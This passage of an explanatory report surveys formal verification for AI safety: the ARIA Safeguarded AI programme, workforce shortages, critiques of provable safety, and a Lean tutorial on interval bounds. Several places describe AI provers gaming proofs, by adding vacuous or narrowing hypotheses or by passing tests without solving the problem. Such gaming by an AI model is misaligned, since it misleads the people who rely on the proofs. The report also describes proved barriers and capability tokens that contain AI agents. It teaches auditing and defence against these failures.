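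Next the auditor runs `#print axioms stops_in_time`. An entry called `sorryAx` would mean the proof has a gap, and one called `brakes_work` would mean somebody had assumed the conclusion. The auditor also checks the theorem statement for added hypotheses. An AI prover might have assumed that the speed falls at every step, which sounds like a description of braking. But the speed is a natural number and cannot keep falling forever, so no robot satisfies the assumption. The theorem would then hold for any controller, and the list of axioms would still be clean.

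The auditor builds the project from source in a sandbox on a separate machine, using pinned versions of Lean and mathlib and none of the company's compiled files. Then `lake check --paranoid` runs the other kernels, and comparator checks the proof against a statement the auditor typed in independently.

Those kernels would all have accepted the first theorem too, the one about the robot that never stops. None of them can check whether the real brakes reduce the robot's speed by one cell per step, so the auditor still has to ask for measurements from the corridor.

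## Expertise sought by the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, the UK programme whose thesis Ammann wrote, funds work that uses several of the skills described so far. Its calls for proposals show which skills were sought and when. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, started the programme in mid-2024 with a budget of £59 million, and it is due to end in late 2027.

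### The original plan

The programme first set out to build a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that would use world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. The first, Scaffolding, would supply the languages and software for writing world models and checking certificates. The second, Machine Learning, would use frontier AI to help experts build the models, and would train autonomous systems that people could verify. The third, Applications, would use such a system in a safety-critical setting, such as an energy network or a clinical trial.

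ARIA wanted one organisation to run the whole machine-learning area. It planned to pay up to five teams to write full proposals over three and a half months. ARIA then invited bids for a single grant of £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. The winner had to be a non-profit with strong governance and security as well as good researchers.

Nine teams began work on applications, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Some of this work depended on knowing an industry well. For a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, a team led by the heads of the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the business and built mathematical models of how it operates.

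### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area

ARIA never awarded the £18 million. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director and the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). He said that every frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to "come online soon by default", so a team dedicated to developing them seemed much less valuable. Close to the deadline, he told colleagues that he would probably turn down every applicant, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

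The money went to the scaffolding area instead. Dalrymple argued that better models would make open-source verification tools more valuable, and that AI companies could use the tools to train those models. Proofs checked by the kernel are harder to game than tests because a proof has to cover every case, whereas a model can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the problem.

The applications area changed a few months later. ARIA had hoped to show that a system with guarantees was a much safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chatbot. This plan depended on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA concluded was false. It dropped the second round of projects on energy, transport and similar systems and turned to cybersecurity, but allowed the first-round projects to finish. Ammann, who took over as director when Dalrymple became an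 adviser, adds that countries had become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI's effects.

ARIA also renumbered its technical areas (TAs), so "TA2" means different things in documents from 2025 and from late 2026:

| Original name | Name since May 2026 |
|---|---|
| TA1 Scaffolding | TA1 Tooling |
| TA2 Machine Learning | Cancelled |
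| TA3 Applications | TA2 Applications |

Dalrymple's forecast has held up well for proof-writing. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Specialists still helped produce this capability, so "by default" seems to have meant that someone other than ARIA would pay for the expertise. Anthropic worked with the verification company Theorem, and Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had both worked on compact proofs, co-wrote the report.

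The forecast is less certain for the other half of the cancelled work, training autonomous systems that people can verify. In the 2026 competition, the best neural network verifier still failed on many small vision transformers. Better proof-writing does not by itself make a trained network easier to verify.

### What each area asked for

The current areas need very different people. The table draws on the calls for proposals and Ammann's thesis.

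| Area | Task | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 Theory | Define languages for world models, specifications and certificates | Dynamical systems, probability, category theory, type theory, proof theory |
| TA1.2 Infrastructure | Build software that stores and checks them | Databases, version control, proof checking, compilers |
| TA1.3 Interaction | Help people write and audit them | Human-computer interaction |
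| TA1.4 Social and institutional questions | Decide whose preferences count and who can rely on a proof | Economics, law, politics, social science |
| TA2 Applications | Build verified security software and attack it | Security, systems engineering, formal methods, AI-assisted engineering |

The theory call funded 22 projects, mostly at British universities. ARIA asked for a single "dissertation-length definition" of the languages, with a precise syntax and meaning. Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham works on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, the kind used to bound the slipping robot's risk. Alexandra Silva, at University College London and Cornell, worked on automated reasoning about distributed systems that use randomness. Other projects cover Petri nets (diagrams of processes that run at the same time), types for probabilistic programs and the philosophy of applied category theory.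 Three of the 22 project titles refer to machine learning, learning theory or neural networks.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven of the projects as closed and at least 11 as active as of September 2026. Two of the three projects with learning or neural networks in their titles had closed. This is weak evidence that ARIA lost interest in the subject, because a closed project may simply have finished.

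The infrastructure and interaction areas shared a funding call in early 2025. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice, *ARIA*, the call offered £14.2 million for three to six teams of software developers. The infrastructure teams were to turn the theory into working software, including its type checker, proof checker and version control.

Ammann's thesis explains why this needs database engineers. Suppose one AI agent raises the corridor robot's top speed in the world model while another proves that the robot stops in time at the old speed. Because the agents edited different files, ordinary version control merges their work without reporting a conflict, and the broken proof goes unnoticed until somebody rechecks the project. Ammann wants a database that checks the proofs as part of saving any change, so that the attempted merge would identify the theorem that the new speed breaks.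 Each agent would work on its own copy of the data, so dozens could try different proofs at once, and the database would recheck only what a change affects.

For the interaction area, ARIA wanted interfaces that let people write and review world models and specifications, or check sample runs of a system for anything odd. Ammann's later list adds software that compares a running system with its world model. If the robot's wheels slipped once in every 500 commands instead of once in 10,000, the software would warn people that the safety proof no longer applied.

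A separate call on social and institutional questions sought economists, lawyers, and social and political scientists. One problem is how to set an acceptable level of risk when the people affected disagree or have not thought about it, which draws on social choice theory and the study of bargaining. Another is how a regulator can know that a company's proof applies to the system the company sells. For this, Ammann suggests cryptography, especially zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. The original call did not seek cryptographers.

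### The bet on category theory

*Category theory* is a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine, largely ignoring what they are made of. Nine of the 22 theory projects use its terms in their titles.

The corridor robot illustrates why Ammann thinks category theory will help. Differential equations describe the motor, a Markov decision process describes the slipping wheels, a program controls the robot and a neural network reads the camera. Each part has its own modelling language and proof methods. Engineers can draw the whole robot as boxes joined by wires, and category theory can supply rules for which boxes may be joined and what the combined diagram means. If it also shows when guarantees about the boxes together imply a guarantee about the whole diagram, a team can replace the camera network without redoing the proof about the motor.

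Ammann wants a common foundation on which people can define all modelling languages, because choosing one existing language would limit what the tools could describe. The foundation should allow infinitely many states and handle both risks with known probabilities, like the slipping wheels, and those without, like the passer-by who shoves the robot. Ammann compares this ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind SQL databases.

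The comparison explains the goal but is not evidence that the programme will reach it. Generality may reduce speed. Verified algorithms for Markov decision processes can exploit a finite list of states, and a language that does not assume such a list needs other methods. ARIA recognised the problem in its call, which required representations that computers can handle in practice. The foundation also has to be readable to people. Ammann expects AI agents to be its heaviest users, and they may cope well with abstract mathematics, but human auditors must understand each specification.

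ARIA spread its risk, since 13 of the 22 titles show no obvious use of category theory. Its bet on category theory may not be tested in practice for some time, because the applications projects use methods that already work, the cybersecurity call does not list category theory among the skills sought, and Ammann expects the most important uses of the tools to come after the programme ends.

### Builders and attackers

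In May 2026 Ammann's cybersecurity call offered £20 million for software components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. According to the call, attackers have the advantage only because of how people build software today. Someone attacking over a network needs an input that makes the code misbehave, and no such input exists if a proof rules out all such behaviour. The call's main precedent is HACMS, the American programme on hack-resistant vehicles led by Kathleen Fisher, who is now ARIA's chief executive.

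The argument does not cover phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or leaks through physical effects such as timing. According to the call, purely technical attacks account for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the total cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success against them would leave most of that cost.

The call had two tracks, one for *Blue Teams* that build and verify components and one for a single *Red Team* that attacks all of them. No organisation can do both jobs. Each eight-week sprint has six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack, and one for reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. The Red Team can watch the Blue Teams' work throughout. It looks for what the proofs miss, such as an incomplete specification or a false assumption about the hardware, so the call rules out penetration-testing firms that have no real engagement with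 formal methods.

Two of the suggested targets concern AI directly. One is a barrier around a language model. The team would prove that every message, tool call or command from the model passes through a fixed series of checks before it leaves the system. The proof would not cover whether each check correctly recognises harmful content. The other is a system that gives each agent unforgeable tokens for the tools and files it may use. An agent whose only token is for one temporary file could not delete the payroll database, even if an attacker had taken control of the agent.

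Both designs treat the model as a possible attacker. A team needs to know how the surrounding software runs the model and what an agent can do with its tools, but does not need to understand the model's weights.

A Blue Team should combine security, systems engineering, formal methods and AI-assisted engineering. According to the call, proposals that don't make AI central are unlikely to succeed. The team should also include people who can choose a realistic threat model and say exactly what a proof covers. These skills can belong to different people. Applicants had to explain who would design the system, write and test the specification, set up the AI workflow, handle the proofs and get the result into use.

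ARIA also set up an online platform where applicants could list their expertise and look for collaborators with the skills they lacked. ARIA evidently expected some good applicants to have only part of the combination. The platform is weak evidence of a shortage, because an optional contact list takes little effort to set up and few research groups cover four fields anyway.

ARIA expected to fund three to six Blue Teams and one Red Team through the call, but it backed eight projects with £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Applications for further Blue Teams remain open and are reviewed every quarter.

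### What the change implies about demand

The change of course shifted ARIA's money from people who would develop AI models to people who use existing models or build tools for them. The cancelled grant would have created an organisation for machine learning researchers interested in verification. The cybersecurity projects need AI expertise, but mainly in running many AI provers, noticing when they cheat and checking that the specification matches what the team intended.

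The eight projects also employ few people. The call describes a typical team of two to four, so if all eight follow this pattern, their core teams have 16 to 32 people in total. A typical team also has up to £200,000 for computing in an average sprint, or up to £1.4 million over seven sprints, which is nearly half of a £3 million grant.

People trained in both fields are still useful. Dalrymple cancelled the grant because he expected AI companies to do the work anyway, and Anthropic's collaboration with Theorem suggests that some of the demand moved to industry. The combination is also useful inside the programme, whose science and technology lead, Agustín Martínez Suñé, does research on formal verification and machine learning.

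Ammann is considering another call for applications in 2027. If it covers machines controlled by neural networks, teams will need people who can train a network that a verifier can check, which is part of what the cancelled grant would have paid for.

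## Whether people with both skills are the bottleneck

ARIA lets its cybersecurity teams divide their skills among several people. Other advocates of provable safety worry that too few individuals combine machine learning with formal methods, the general name for techniques of specification and proof. Their argument has four steps:

1. Proving AI systems safe takes formal methods and machine learning together.
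2. Few people know both.
3. Training more of them takes years.
4. A shortage of people therefore limits progress.

The essay *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* makes a similar case for cybersecurity. It urges philanthropists to maximise the number of formal-methods experts worldwide before AI-assisted crime overwhelms the software behind banks and hospitals. Its possible sources of staff are established verification groups, such as those at Galois and NASA, which have the experience but perhaps not enough interest in AI, and newer companies such as Axiom, Harmonic and Theorem, which are interested in AI but may have less experience.

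### When one person needs both skills

A proof that depends on how a network works is hard to divide between specialists. Jason Gross came to compact proofs from software verification, where he had helped verify encryption code for secure web connections. He told Filan that he began each proof by choosing how much computation it could use, then went through the network part by part, looking for the cases that captured the most variation within that limit. He needed to understand networks to choose the cases, and proofs to tell which choices would give a valid bound.

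Most other work is easier to divide between specialists. With Vehicle, the language that links network verifiers to proof assistants, one specialist can write the proof about the robot while another runs a verifier on its neural network. Only connecting the two results requires some knowledge of both sides, so a team of five might need just one person who has it.

A team that builds a barrier around a model may need no machine learning research. Published projects also show that specialists can get far by working together, as in Anthropic's collaboration with Theorem. On Axiom's finite-groups project, at most about three of the 31 contributors did both engineering and mathematics, although that project combined different skills from the ones at issue here. Failed collaborations are rarely published, so these cases show that specialists can replace people with both skills, but not how often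 they succeed.

### Counting the people

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) estimated that "maybe a few hundred" people could write proofs like seL4's, but called this a wild guess. The available counts measure something broader. Those below come from Lean FRO and its published history of Lean.

| Measure | Figure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Lean's online chat | Over 5,000 (November 2021), over 10,000 (September 2024) | Includes people who joined and left Lean |
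| Installations from the main VS Code store | Over 100,000 (September 2025), 143,000 (June 2026) | One person may install it several times |
| GitHub repositories that depend on Lean | Over 9,000 (June 2026) | One person can own many |
| University courses taught with Lean | Over 50 (May 2025) | Gives no number of students or level of skill |

These figures show fast growth in interest, but not who can verify software or train a network. Better data would be hard to collect. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), some members opposed any tracking of users, and one pointed out that a survey would mostly reach people already active in the chat.

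Other possible measures also have gaps. Counting conference attendees includes visitors from other fields along with experts, and counting doctorates misses people who learned on the job. Counting authors who publish in both fields would come closest to answering the question, but it would miss engineers who don't publish and include people who contributed only one of the two skills to a joint paper.

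Experts in proof are not interchangeable either. According to the essay on funding, a mathematician hired to lead security work might have a large gap in knowledge, because mathematical proofs tend to be deep and general and use few axioms, whereas security proofs are broad, shallow and specific to one system. Many of mathlib's contributors would have the same gap.

Gross, a member of Rocq's development team, roughly estimated that zero to two performance engineers had worked on Rocq in its 40 years, and explained that professors, postdocs and doctoral students had written most of the system. The estimate is weak evidence of a shortage of people with both skills, because making a proof assistant faster requires no machine learning. It suggests a lack of paid posts, which Lean has avoided by attracting large donations.

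A small workforce is a shortage only if employers want more people than they can find, and for decades most did not. *Formally verifying industry cryptography* (2022) reports that experienced engineers at Galois needed about nine person-months to verify two cryptographic algorithms for Amazon. Kleppmann argues that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Few people learned to write such proofs, and most employers would not have paid for that work.

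### Who is hiring

For 25 years, the trading firm Jane Street told people it was not interested in formal methods, apart from special cases such as hardware design. It is now building a formal methods team because AI has made proofs easier to write and has produced much more code that needs checking.

Jane Street's advertisement for a *Formal Methods Engineer* offers a base salary of $250,000 to $300,000, plus a possible bonus. The firm asks for deep experience with formal methods and excellent software engineering, but not for machine learning. The salary would show a shortage only if it exceeded what the firm pays other engineers with similar experience. Even so, a safety project that wants to hire the same person has to compete with that salary.

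Harmonic, which develops the AI prover Aristotle, has advertised both kinds of job. *Research Engineer, Formal Methods* (2026) is for someone to develop algorithms and models that integrate AI with formal methods. Another advertisement, on the site of the venture-capital firm Index Ventures, is for someone to help customers use Aristotle. Its minimum requirements include a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, practical work in verification or theorem proving, and skill with one proof assistant, but not machine learning. Three advertisements are a tiny sample, but they suggest that employers want both skills mainly from people who build AI provers.

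Other organisations also compete for people with these skills. Pramaana Labs, a start-up that uses Lean for verification, announced $27 million in funding in June 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all use Lean, and Amazon gave Lean FRO its largest single donation in July. In *AI security via formal methods*, Quinn was looking for someone with a logician's skills who could assemble existing parts into a working tool and get it to users.

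Leaders may be the hardest to hire. According to the essay on funding, the most senior researchers will be almost impossible to recruit quickly. Successful professors cannot easily take leave, new ones risk losing tenure, and doctoral students lack experience and contacts. Many professors are also sceptical of AI. This is one writer's assessment, but the difficulty is real, and a large training programme would not fix it for years.

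### What has happened to the older career advice

Around 2020 and 2021, people advising newcomers to AI safety considered formal verification a long shot. Proof assistants were hard to use, and the best-known verified systems were small. Nobody could state formally what made a general-purpose AI safe, and commercial developers might have ignored a proof method even if researchers had perfected one. Some advisers thought anyone good enough at verification should work directly on alignment instead.

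AI provers have since taken over much of the work of writing proofs, and companies have started to pay for the results. Much of the work now has a more modest aim, which is to protect ordinary software from AI-assisted attackers, and this does not require a definition of safe AI. The old advice is therefore out of date about jobs and tools, but the doubt it raised about specifying the safety of a general-purpose system still applies.

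### How long training takes

Kleppmann says that writing proofs about software by hand requires "PhD-level training". The essay on funding proposes an online course of two to three months to teach software engineers to use AI-based verification tools on real programs. For researchers who already know formal methods, it suggests a seasonal school on AI safety, current models and how to build agents.

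Adam Chlipala, a verification researcher, defended the longer route in a reply. He would bet that a single American research group produces more people "very well-trained for this task" than all AI safety fellowships combined. Chlipala has an interest here, since he invited funders to contact him, and neither he nor the essay gives completion rates or later results. The two proposals also train people for different jobs, since a doctorate can prepare someone to design a new verification tool, while a short course might prepare an engineer to use one.

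AI assistance strengthens the case for short courses. Jane Street finds that a programmer may know why a system works but not how to express this in a form that a proof system accepts. Models can supply much of that technical knowledge, which "broaden[s] the set of people" who can use the tools, though the models still need human guidance on complex proofs. Before current AI provers existed, DARPA (2023) announced a programme with the same goal, called PROVERS, to make formal methods usable by ordinary software developers and systems engineers. If such tools work, a project needs fewer experts, and it matters less that experts take years to train.

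### Dickson's objection and the replies

Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed-safe AI, thinks a safety programme could hire as many people with both skills as it wanted and still fail to give strong guarantees against the most serious threats, because the main obstacle is modelling the physical world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of Dalrymple's co-authors, quotes his main arguments. For example, engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but the proof covered only faults in the code, not the landing itself or a defective transistor.

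Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting state of a complex system, such as a human body, in enough detail to predict what will happen to it. He accepts that AI will help people find proofs, but expects its help with models and specifications to come too late to matter. He adds that even a correct proof about a DNA synthesiser would not show its owner whether the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof.

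The defence replies, in line with Dalrymple and colleagues, that a cautious model does not have to be exact or include every physical detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, and the hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. Adding three imaginary springs made the simulation accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. This only partly supports the reply, because the error from the springs had no proven limit. The defence suggests monitoring such a robot and switching to a backup controller if its behaviour departs from the model.

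For biology, the defence proposes testing whether a virus can enter a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. Researchers would model how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no protein lets the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the defence concedes that the full plan is beyond current capabilities. It suggests using cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to link a proof to a particular machine.

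In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the more ambitious argument that building AI systems that provably meet human requirements is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). They expect advanced AI to make such systems feasible soon by automating verification and mechanistic interpretability. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that their proposal for DNA synthesisers would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing library with about a million users, and is not opposed to formal verification.

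A narrower version of the synthesiser proposal avoids most of the biology. The machine would refuse to make any DNA sequence that lacked a regulator's digital signature, and the proof would cover only that refusal. People would still have to judge which sequences were safe, so the proof would guard against unauthorised use but not against a regulator mistakenly approving a dangerous sequence.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) would, like Gross, avoid proofs about large networks by having a network write verified code that people deploy in its place. His example is an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station. He conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to turn a larger share of what they know into code.

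This answers Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that networks with billions of parameters are far too large to verify. It doesn't answer Dickson's objection, because a verified rocket program still needs a model of the rocket. Tegmark's example works well because engineers understand orbital motion, but nobody has an equally good model of how people respond to persuasive messages. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit programs can match machine learning at the tasks it does best, and notes that a simple loop can turn a tool that suggests actions into an agent that takes them.

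Dickson is therefore right about harms that depend on open-ended human behaviour, and the defence itself says that its approach does not suit chatbots. According to the defence, the approach is more likely to succeed with electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. More staff could speed up that work, which the defence calls "very labour intensive", but many of them would have to be power engineers or biologists who can judge which simplifications are cautious and which are dangerous. Training more people in both Lean and machine learning would not supply that knowledge.

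### Where AI provers move the shortage

In early 2025 Gross thought that leading models were nearly able to write routine software proofs, and that most of what remained was engineering. He expected computation to replace much of the work of PhD-level engineers. The AI provers of late 2026 show that he was largely right about proof-writing, so a shortage of people who can write proofs by hand matters much less.

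Agents have also begun to take over other parts of the work. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that study a codebase, write specifications and prove theorems with almost no human labour. On three real codebases, they produced more than 1,200 checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are better evidence than the number of theorems, because an agent can prove many theorems that aren't useful.

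Kleppmann, like Ammann, expects the difficulty to move to specification, but he thinks writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. Whether this ends the shortage depends on how much more verification employers want once it is cheaper. Suppose a job that took an expert nine months now takes one month of specifying and auditing. The same experts could then do nine times as many jobs, but if employers want 20 times as many, the shortage gets worse. Jane Street's change of mind shows that demand can rise when the cost falls.

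Experts disagree about how hard the remaining specification work will be. According to the essay on funding, much of what old software is supposed to do is recorded only in emails, bug reports and people's memories, where an agent may never find it. *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods* gives a more hopeful view, describing writing specifications as a skill that people develop, much as they learn to code.

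Chlipala thinks that recovering old requirements will matter little in the long term. He would have AI redesign a whole nuclear power plant around the simpler goal of producing electricity safely, rather than reconstruct the specification of one of its control programs. Another commenter's more immediate example is Linux, which nobody can fully specify, although it is easy to state that no program inside a sandbox may write to a file outside it. These suggestions work best where people can replace the system or isolate the part that matters. A hospital that must keep its old equipment running may not be able to do either.

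Making proofs easier to produce also creates work for people who maintain the tools. The essay reports that a frontier model found soundness bugs in Z3, Rocq, Kani and Verus, which could let a false claim pass. Of the tools it names, only ACL2 had none. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* notes that researchers have also written dozens of incompatible definitions of what C programs mean. Two correct proofs based on different definitions may not combine into a proof about one system. AI can help write a common definition, but the people who build the tools have to agree to use it.

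According to the essay, novices will mainly struggle to tell useful assurance from "proofslop", machine-written proofs of little value. An engineer can now learn to produce checked theorems long before learning to judge them. A project that hires ten such engineers still needs someone with enough experience to notice when their theorems don't match the actual robot.

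## How machine learning researchers can learn the work

A machine learning researcher already has much of the necessary background. Programming experience makes Lean's functions and types easier to learn. Linear algebra is enough to understand most of what a neural network verifier does, and probability is enough to understand the slipping robot example.

Most machine learning researchers lack practice in stating claims formally, and few have proved anything about a program by induction or studied the semantics of a programming language. A researcher can measure 99 per cent accuracy on a test set without stating every assumption, but a theorem has to include all its assumptions and hold for every input.

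### Three routes through the textbooks

The mathematical route starts with the Natural Number Game, in which the player proves facts about addition in a web browser, one tactic at a time. Next comes the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*, whose readers solve exercises in an editor and learn to find and use theorems in mathlib. Buzzard's *Formalising Mathematics* is a handbook for people with about the experience of a final-year mathematics student. Someone who has rarely written proofs could begin with *The Mechanics of Proof*, which *An Introduction to Lean 4* lists as lecture notes for students early in their degree. The Lean course in Mehta's *Formalising Mathematics* (2026) ran from January to March, which gives an idea of the time involved. A learner who finishes this route can state and prove results like the 1 per cent bound on the slipping robot, but may never have proved anything about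 a loop in a program.

The software route has a textbook for each main proof assistant. *Software Foundations* uses Rocq, and its first volume is the book that Theorem Labs had AI translate into Lean. *Concrete Semantics* uses Isabelle, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Logical Verification* uses Lean. In all three, the learner writes small functional programs, proves facts about them by induction, defines the semantics of a toy language with assignments and loops, and proves that programs in it meet their specifications. *Concrete Semantics* also verifies a program that computes intervals for variables, much as interval bound propagation does for a network.

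The binary search example on Lean's website is a good exercise. It proves that if the search returns nothing, the value is absent from the sorted array. The tactic `fun_induction` splits the proof into one case for each path through the program, and `grind` proves every case. A learner who can explain why each case holds is ready to find invariants for other small programs.

The specification route involves little proof-writing. The learner starts with a model checker such as Spin, builds a small model of the agent that deletes files, writes the approval rule in temporal logic and looks for counterexamples. The learner then uses a neural network verifier to check a network small enough to work out by hand, and compares the verifier's answer with the hand calculation. Next, the learner runs the verifier on networks with a known fault, which it should find. By the end, the learner can turn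 a requirement into a query, recognise a vacuous result and interpret a timeout. This route suits someone who trains networks for a living, because they already know the networks being checked, but it doesn't teach anyone to prove that a program is correct.

### Starting with an AI agent

A newer way to learn is to have an AI agent formalize a theorem the learner already understands. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes how he and his collaborators formalized a 145-page paper of his in about 36 hours, producing 270,000 lines of Lean. In April he did not expect to be formalizing his own papers by the end of the year.

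*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician with little programming experience, learned Lean. In autumn 2025 he took a course that began with the Natural Number Game, covered some theory and went on to reading and writing proofs. He calls himself probably the worst student in the class, but about ten hours of class time were enough for him later to check "confidently" that AI had formalized his papers correctly. He and a colleague started using language models to formalize papers in February 2026 and had two joint papers in Lean within a month.

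Taylor lets an AI model write the Lean code with little guidance when he wants to check quickly that a theorem is right. He guides the definitions and statements when he wants to explore how a long proof fits together, and leaves the rest to the model. He also verifies parts of a paper before the whole is finished. A typical paper of over 100 pages in his field divides into five or six largely independent parts, and checking each one makes it safer to build ambitious work on it.

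*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, gives practical instructions. The user installs Lean and a coding agent, learns to read Lean statements, and gives the agent the paper to formalize with a basic set of prompts. These prompts suit papers under 150 pages that rely only on their own content and mathlib. The user must then check that the theorem Lean accepted, including its definitions and assumptions, matches the one in the paper. An AI-written project also needs the other audit steps described earlier.

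Liehr and colleagues used a game to teach people to read Lean. They asked a language model for two Lean versions of a theorem, one taken directly from mathlib and one containing a subtle error. The players had to find the error. A machine learning researcher could play the same game with a claim about a network's accuracy or a rule for an agent.

Other tools prompt the user when judgement matters. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) describes a system that stops whenever a statement in the paper being formalized has more than one reading and asks that paper's author which one is right. It also leaves the author every decision that could change what the paper claims. Without such a tool, the user has to slow the agent down. In UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026), a researcher reviewed the agent's to-do list and told it to go step by step. The agent began with definitions and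 basic lemmas, the stage when a wrong definition takes the least work to correct.

### Whether delegating proofs teaches people to judge them

Taylor's account supports the view that a person can learn to check Lean without first becoming good at writing it. He also reports that Lukas Liehr, who had never used Lean before March 2026, became fluent within a few weeks. Both men are research mathematicians who were checking theorems they knew well, and both describe a success. Siu and colleagues also found, when they tested people on specifications, that confidence is weak evidence of being right.

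The small trial by Collins and colleagues suggests the opposite, but the evidence is weak because the participant who relied most on AI and did badly was also inexperienced.

Some experienced users think that writing proofs by hand teaches things that delegating them does not. Filippo Nuccio, a mathlib maintainer, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) that people understand mathematics better by formalizing it. Taylor agrees that formalizing a theorem to mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it, because the author has to find the best way to state the theorem. These are opinions, but the skill is relevant because choosing how to state a claim is most of what a specification writer does.

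Taylor can compare the Lean theorem with the one in his paper, but a machine learning researcher working on a new robot has no published theorem to compare against. It therefore seems sensible for researchers to write some statements and short proofs by hand before delegating longer ones. They can then measure their progress by keeping score in the spot-the-error game.

### A first project: interval bounds for two ReLU units

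A suitable first project is to prove that interval bounds are *sound* for the small network verified by hand earlier, meaning that the network's output always lies between them. The learner can work in Lean's web editor or on their own computer. According to *Setting Up a Lean Project*, `lake init . math` creates a project that uses mathlib, and `lake exe cache get` saves hours by downloading a compiled copy of mathlib.

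The definitions come first:

```
import Mathlib

def relu (z : ℚ) : ℚ := max z 0

def net (x1 x2 : ℚ) : ℚ :=
  relu (x1 + x2) + relu (x1 - x2)

def lo (l1 l2 u2 : ℚ) : ℚ :=
  relu (l1 + l2) + relu (l1 - u2)

def hi (u1 l2 u2 : ℚ) : ℚ :=
  relu (u1 + u2) + relu (u1 - l2)
```

Here ℚ is the type of fractions, which Lean can calculate with exactly. The first input lies between `l1` and `u1`, and the second between `l2` and `u2`. The difference `x1 - x2` is smallest when `x1` is `l1` and `x2` is `u2`, so `lo` contains `l1 - u2`. Before proving anything, the learner should run `#eval hi 1 (-1) 1`, which gives 4, the same upper bound calculated by hand earlier.

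The next step is to write the theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof, to see whether the statement compiles, and read it closely. The proof then needs one lemma, that a larger input never gives a ReLU a smaller output:

```
theorem relu_mono {a b : ℚ} (h : a ≤ b) :
    relu a ≤ relu b := by
  unfold relu
  exact max_le_max h le_rfl

theorem bounds_sound (l1 u1 l2 u2 x1 x2 : ℚ)
    (a : l1 ≤ x1) (b : x1 ≤ u1)
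    (c : l2 ≤ x2) (d : x2 ≤ u2) :
    lo l1 l2 u2 ≤ net x1 x2 ∧
    net x1 x2 ≤ hi u1 l2 u2 := by
  unfold lo hi net
  constructor <;>
    exact add_le_add (relu_mono (by linarith))
      (relu_mono (by linarith))
```

The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into the lower bound and the upper bound. For each, `linarith` proves the inequalities about the ReLUs' inputs, `relu_mono` shows that they also hold for the outputs, and `add_le_add` adds the results. If a later version of mathlib renames one of these lemmas, Lean will report an error at the line that uses it, and finding the new name is a useful exercise.

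The most instructive mistake is to write `u1 - u2` in `hi` instead of `u1 - l2`. When both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the wrong formula gives 2, which is the network's true maximum, so every test on that square passes and the bound looks better than the correct one. But when `x1` lies between 0 and 1 and `x2` between −3 and 0, the formula still gives 2, although the input (1, −3) produces 4. Lean catches the error because `linarith` cannot prove `x1 - x2 ≤ u1 - u2`. Such slips happen in research too. According to Xena, a sign error has led to the retraction of three of the papers that OpenAI released without Lean code.

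The learner can then ask an AI agent to repair the faulty version. An agent that is free to edit the theorem could make the proof go through by adding the assumption `u2 ≤ x2`. Together with `x2 ≤ u2`, this forces `x2` to equal `u2`, so the theorem would cover only one edge of the box. A similar problem arises if the learner enters the ends of the box in the wrong order. With a lower limit of 1 and an upper limit of −1 for both inputs, `hi` returns 0, and the theorem still holds because no number is both at least 1 and at most −1.

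If a learner uses natural numbers instead of fractions, Lean accepts the definitions, but the theorem leaves out every negative and fractional input. The correct version, which uses fractions, still ignores rounding.

A sound bound can also be too loose to be useful. The bound of 4, for example, is well above the network's true maximum of 2. To prove that maximum in Lean, the learner has to split the proof into cases, as a verifier does.

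The learner can then extend the project in stages. If they replace the fixed weights with variables, they must handle negative weights, which swap the ends of an interval. They can also replace the two units with a list of layers. This requires a proof by induction on the list, and the proof then covers a network of any depth.

### Fellowships, seminars and mentoring

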